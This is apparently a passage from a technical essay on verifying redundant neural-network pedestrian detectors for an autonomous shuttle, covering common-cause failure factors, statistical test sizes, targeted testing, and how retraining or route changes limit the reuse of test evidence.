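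Adding questions might help, and Govardhan Rao and colleagues designed their extended checklist partly to accommodate new technologies such as AI. However, none of its 70 questions concerns training data or an ODD. The checklist also scores "not applicable" the same as "yes", so an assessor who decided that the two questions on environmental testing made no sense for a network would give the network full marks on both. Compared with two "no" answers, this would lower beta by 0.9 percentage points at a company with a strong safety culture and by 2.7 points at a company with a poor one.

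It would be safer to use the checklist only for the cameras and computers, estimate the networks' joint misses separately, and add the two results.

### Counting joint misses directly

Suppose the developers record n pedestrians and the two networks never miss the same one. If the true rate of joint misses is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

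(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

To show that joint misses are rarer than one in 100,000, the developers need about 300,000 pedestrians. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which concerns lidar object detection, applies the same minimum separately to each condition and calls it necessary but not sufficient. A condition that makes up 1% of the demands contributes only 3,000 of the 300,000, enough to show that joint misses within that condition are rarer than about one in 1,000. Showing that they are rarer than one in 100,000 would take 30 million pedestrians in total if the sampling were random.

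The calculation assumes that the sample is representative, meaning that each kind of demand is as common in it as in service. Suppose 1% of the sampled demands occur in low sun, where the networks jointly miss one pedestrian in 1,000. Low sun then adds one joint miss in 100,000 demands to the overall rate. If the share rises to 10% on December mornings, low sun adds one in 10,000, although neither the networks nor the ODD has changed.

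The demands must also be independent, which 30 pictures of one pedestrian are not. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how much this matters with an example from aviation. A system uses a camera on a taxiing aircraft to detect "No Entry" signs. It examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. The safety assessment allows the system to miss no more than one sign in 5,000.

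If misses in the 12 images are independent, the network can miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images and still meet this target. Pai sets the requirement at 10% and calculates that 26,393 independent samples would be enough to verify it with a suitable margin. So few samples are enough because the requirement applies to a single image, and combining the images is supposed to meet the overall target.

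Now suppose that one sign in 1,000 has faded so badly that the network misses it in every image. The miss rate per image rises only from 10% to 10.09%, a change far too small for the test to detect. But the system now misses at least one sign in 1,000, five times what the target allows. Pai gives reasons for assuming independence, but an assessor who accepts a figure for single images relies on that assumption as heavily as a designer who multiplies the failure rates of two channels.

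A record with no joint misses is also hard to achieve. If the shuttle's true rate were one in 200,000, twice as good as required, the shuttle would have only a 22% chance of encountering 300,000 pedestrians without a joint miss. For a 95% chance, the true rate would have to be about 58 times better than required.

Developers who fix the test size in advance and want to allow for one joint miss need about 474,000 pedestrians. Some assessors would be stricter. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calculates how much more failure-free evidence a cautious assessor needs after a single failure. The amount depends on the assessor's starting assumptions, and under one of the four sets considered, no finite amount is enough.

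### Can redundancy reduce the testing?

Testing each network separately seems more efficient than testing the pair directly, because each network alone can have a much looser target than the pair. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) discusses reducing test targets this way for systems that stay safe as long as one channel works. It describes one statistical model that assumes independent errors and another that allows for dependence, and warns that shared failures could undermine the result.

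How much testing the shuttle needs depends heavily on which failure model the assessor accepts. If its networks failed independently, each could be allowed to miss one pedestrian in 316, and a test with about 950 pedestrians and no misses would be enough to verify that rate. With a beta factor of 10%, each network could miss only one in 10,000, and verifying that would take 30,000 pedestrians.

The developers would then have to show that beta really is below 10%. For that they need about 30 misses by one network, none of them shared by the other. At one miss in 10,000, they would have to record 300,000 pedestrians to collect 30 misses. In general, the number of pedestrians is

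(3/β) ÷ p = 3/(β × p),

where p is now the miss rate of one network. Since β × p is the joint rate, this is the same number as for a direct test of the pair. Redundancy saves testing only if the assessor has other grounds for believing that beta is low.

Different sensors probably provide the best such grounds, but they do not justify assuming independence. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), engineers can often prevent hardware and software faults from affecting several channels. When a component works as designed but does not perform well enough, using different sensor principles can reduce the shared causes but not eliminate them.

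### Targeting the difficult conditions

Developers can collect more evidence about low sun by driving when the sun is low instead of relying on a random sample. By recording 300,000 pedestrians in low sun, they could show a joint miss rate below one in 100,000 in that condition without recording 30 million pedestrians across all conditions. Doing this for 20 conditions would take six million pedestrians, or about 12 million if the assessor wanted 95% confidence that all 20 limits held at once.

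The results of targeted tests need adjusting before they can be used to estimate failure rates in ordinary service. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes re-weighting them by how often each class of conditions occurs in the ODD. Suppose the developers run tests with 100,000 pedestrians, half of them in low sun, and find five joint misses, all in low sun. The raw rate is one in 20,000, and the rate in low sun is one in 10,000. If low sun makes up 1% of real demands, it contributes about one joint miss per million pedestrians in service.

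Because the developers targeted low sun, they have too little evidence about other conditions to support this seemingly excellent result. From the other 50,000 pedestrians, they can conclude only that joint misses in those conditions are rarer than about one in 17,000. The weights may also be wrong. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that when testers estimate input frequencies from data, the guarantee must include the uncertainty in that estimate.

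Targeted testing also requires developers to know which conditions to test. Suppose again that one pedestrian in 2,000 wears reflective strips that make both networks fail. A random sample of 300,000 pedestrians would contain about 150 such people, and the developers would notice the failures. A targeted test with 300,000 pedestrians in low sun might contain none if the developers had hired actors and let them wear their own clothes. Large random samples therefore protect better against conditions nobody has thought of, provided those conditions are not too rare. A detail that appears on one pedestrian in a million has only a 26% chance of appearing in a sample of 300,000.

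For ordinary programs, there is a more powerful way to concentrate the testing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* considers a limit of one failure in a billion, which would take three billion random tests to verify. If mathematical analysis can prove that the program is correct on all but a share w of inputs, then

P(failure) = w × P(failure on the remaining inputs).

With w at one in a million, about 3,000 tests of the remaining inputs would be enough. According to the National Academies, formal verification is not yet an option for large vision networks. It is unclear how to specify formally that an image contains a car, and the available proof methods cover only narrow kinds of disturbance and do not scale to networks of this size. Developers therefore have to rely on testing.

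### When the evidence expires

In one respect, test results transfer better between copies of a network than between transmitters of the same model, because the copies are identical, while the transmitters differ slightly in their materials and assembly. A result from one copy should hold for every copy that runs on equivalent hardware and receives the same kind of input.

Retraining ends this advantage. The Code of Federal Regulations lets a nuclear operator qualify equipment by testing a similar item, if a supporting analysis shows that the result applies. An engineer can often argue that a new label on a transmitter's housing does not affect its resistance to steam. It is hard to see an equivalent argument for a retrained network, because training can change its response to any image. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that even networks that differ only in their random starting values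 disagree on some images.

Software engineers face a milder version of this problem. In the worked examples in IEC's 1997 draft, developers handle a modification by analysing its impact, retesting the changed and affected modules, and revalidating the complete system if the analysis shows this is necessary. This process saves work when modules limit how far a change can spread. A single network has no such boundaries, so the affected module is the whole network.

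Other changes leave more of the evidence intact.

| Change | What the developers can still use | What they need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining one network | Recordings that played no part in the training | A new count of joint misses on those recordings |
| A new camera | The written ODD and the list of conditions to test | New recordings made with that camera |
| A new school on the route | Results for each kind of pedestrian already tested | New estimates of how common each kind is, and tests of any new kind |
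| A wider ODD that allows heavier rain | Results for the old domain, if the networks stay the same | Tests in heavier rain, and of the monitor at its new limit |

Recordings make frequent retraining practical. If a fleet meets 2,000 pedestrians a day, meeting 300,000 takes five months, so developers who retrain every three months would never finish a road test. They could test the new network on stored recordings much faster. However, if they keep adjusting it until it passes, the recordings gradually become training data and stop being an independent test. Recordings also cannot show how an encounter would have developed if the shuttle had braked earlier.

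The National Academies consider frequent updates unavoidable in open environments. When a new kind of vehicle appears, developers need to collect training and verification data for it, retrain the perception system, and possibly change how their own vehicle responds. Unlike a transmitter, which can stay qualified for decades, a network may stay qualified only until its next update.

The IEC checklist gives credit for staggered maintenance, in which technicians finish work on one channel and let the diagnostic tests run before starting on the other. A similar precaution seems useful for the shuttle. Its developers could retrain one network and observe it in service beside the old one before updating the second, because a faulty batch of training images could damage both if they were retrained together.

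The shuttle's surroundings can also change while the network stays the same. An assessor could borrow the designated life from the US nuclear rule, set a limit of perhaps one year for the shuttle, and extend it only if recent recordings still resembled the test data and contained no joint misses. Unlike the life of a cable, this period would have no physical basis, and a new school could make the evidence out of date within a week.

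### What each view would let an assessor claim

Suppose the developers test both networks on 300,000 random pedestrians from the shuttle's route. Each network misses 300, but the two never miss the same pedestrian. An assessor can then claim that joint misses are rarer than one in 100,000 and that beta is below about 1%. The three views differ mainly on how far the assessor may extend this claim.

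If a verified domain protects networks as qualification protects hardware, the claim could cover another route with the same ODD. Engineers reason this way when they install a qualified transmitter in another plant with milder conditions. The assessor would also need results for each condition, and the claim for low sun would still be only one in 1,000. If separate tests showed that one network never missed more than a certain share of pedestrians in any condition, the assessor could claim that the pair would miss no more than that share. This reasoning would most help a company that wants to run shuttles in many cities, but the claim fails if the new city has an important feature that the ODD does not mention.

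An assessor who shares Ryan and McDermid's doubts would probably accept the figure only for these two trained networks and the mix of pedestrians on this route. A matching ODD would not be enough to extend the figure to another city. If examining the networks revealed that both had trouble with reflective strips, the assessor would treat this as a known hazard needing its own safeguard, even though the overall figure met the target. Retraining would require a new examination as well as a new count.

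If the developers derive the domain from data and monitor it, the claim covers only the pedestrians the shuttle meets while the monitor accepts the conditions. If the monitor rejects 10% of the test demands, 270,000 remain, and the limit on joint misses rises slightly to one in 90,000. The developers must also show that the shuttle can stop safely each time the monitor rejects the conditions. On a new route, a low rejection rate would suggest that the conditions resemble the old ones, but not that the networks detect the pedestrians there. The assessor could use that rate to allow a trial with a safety driver, and wait for a new count of joint misses before allowing the shuttle to run without the driver.
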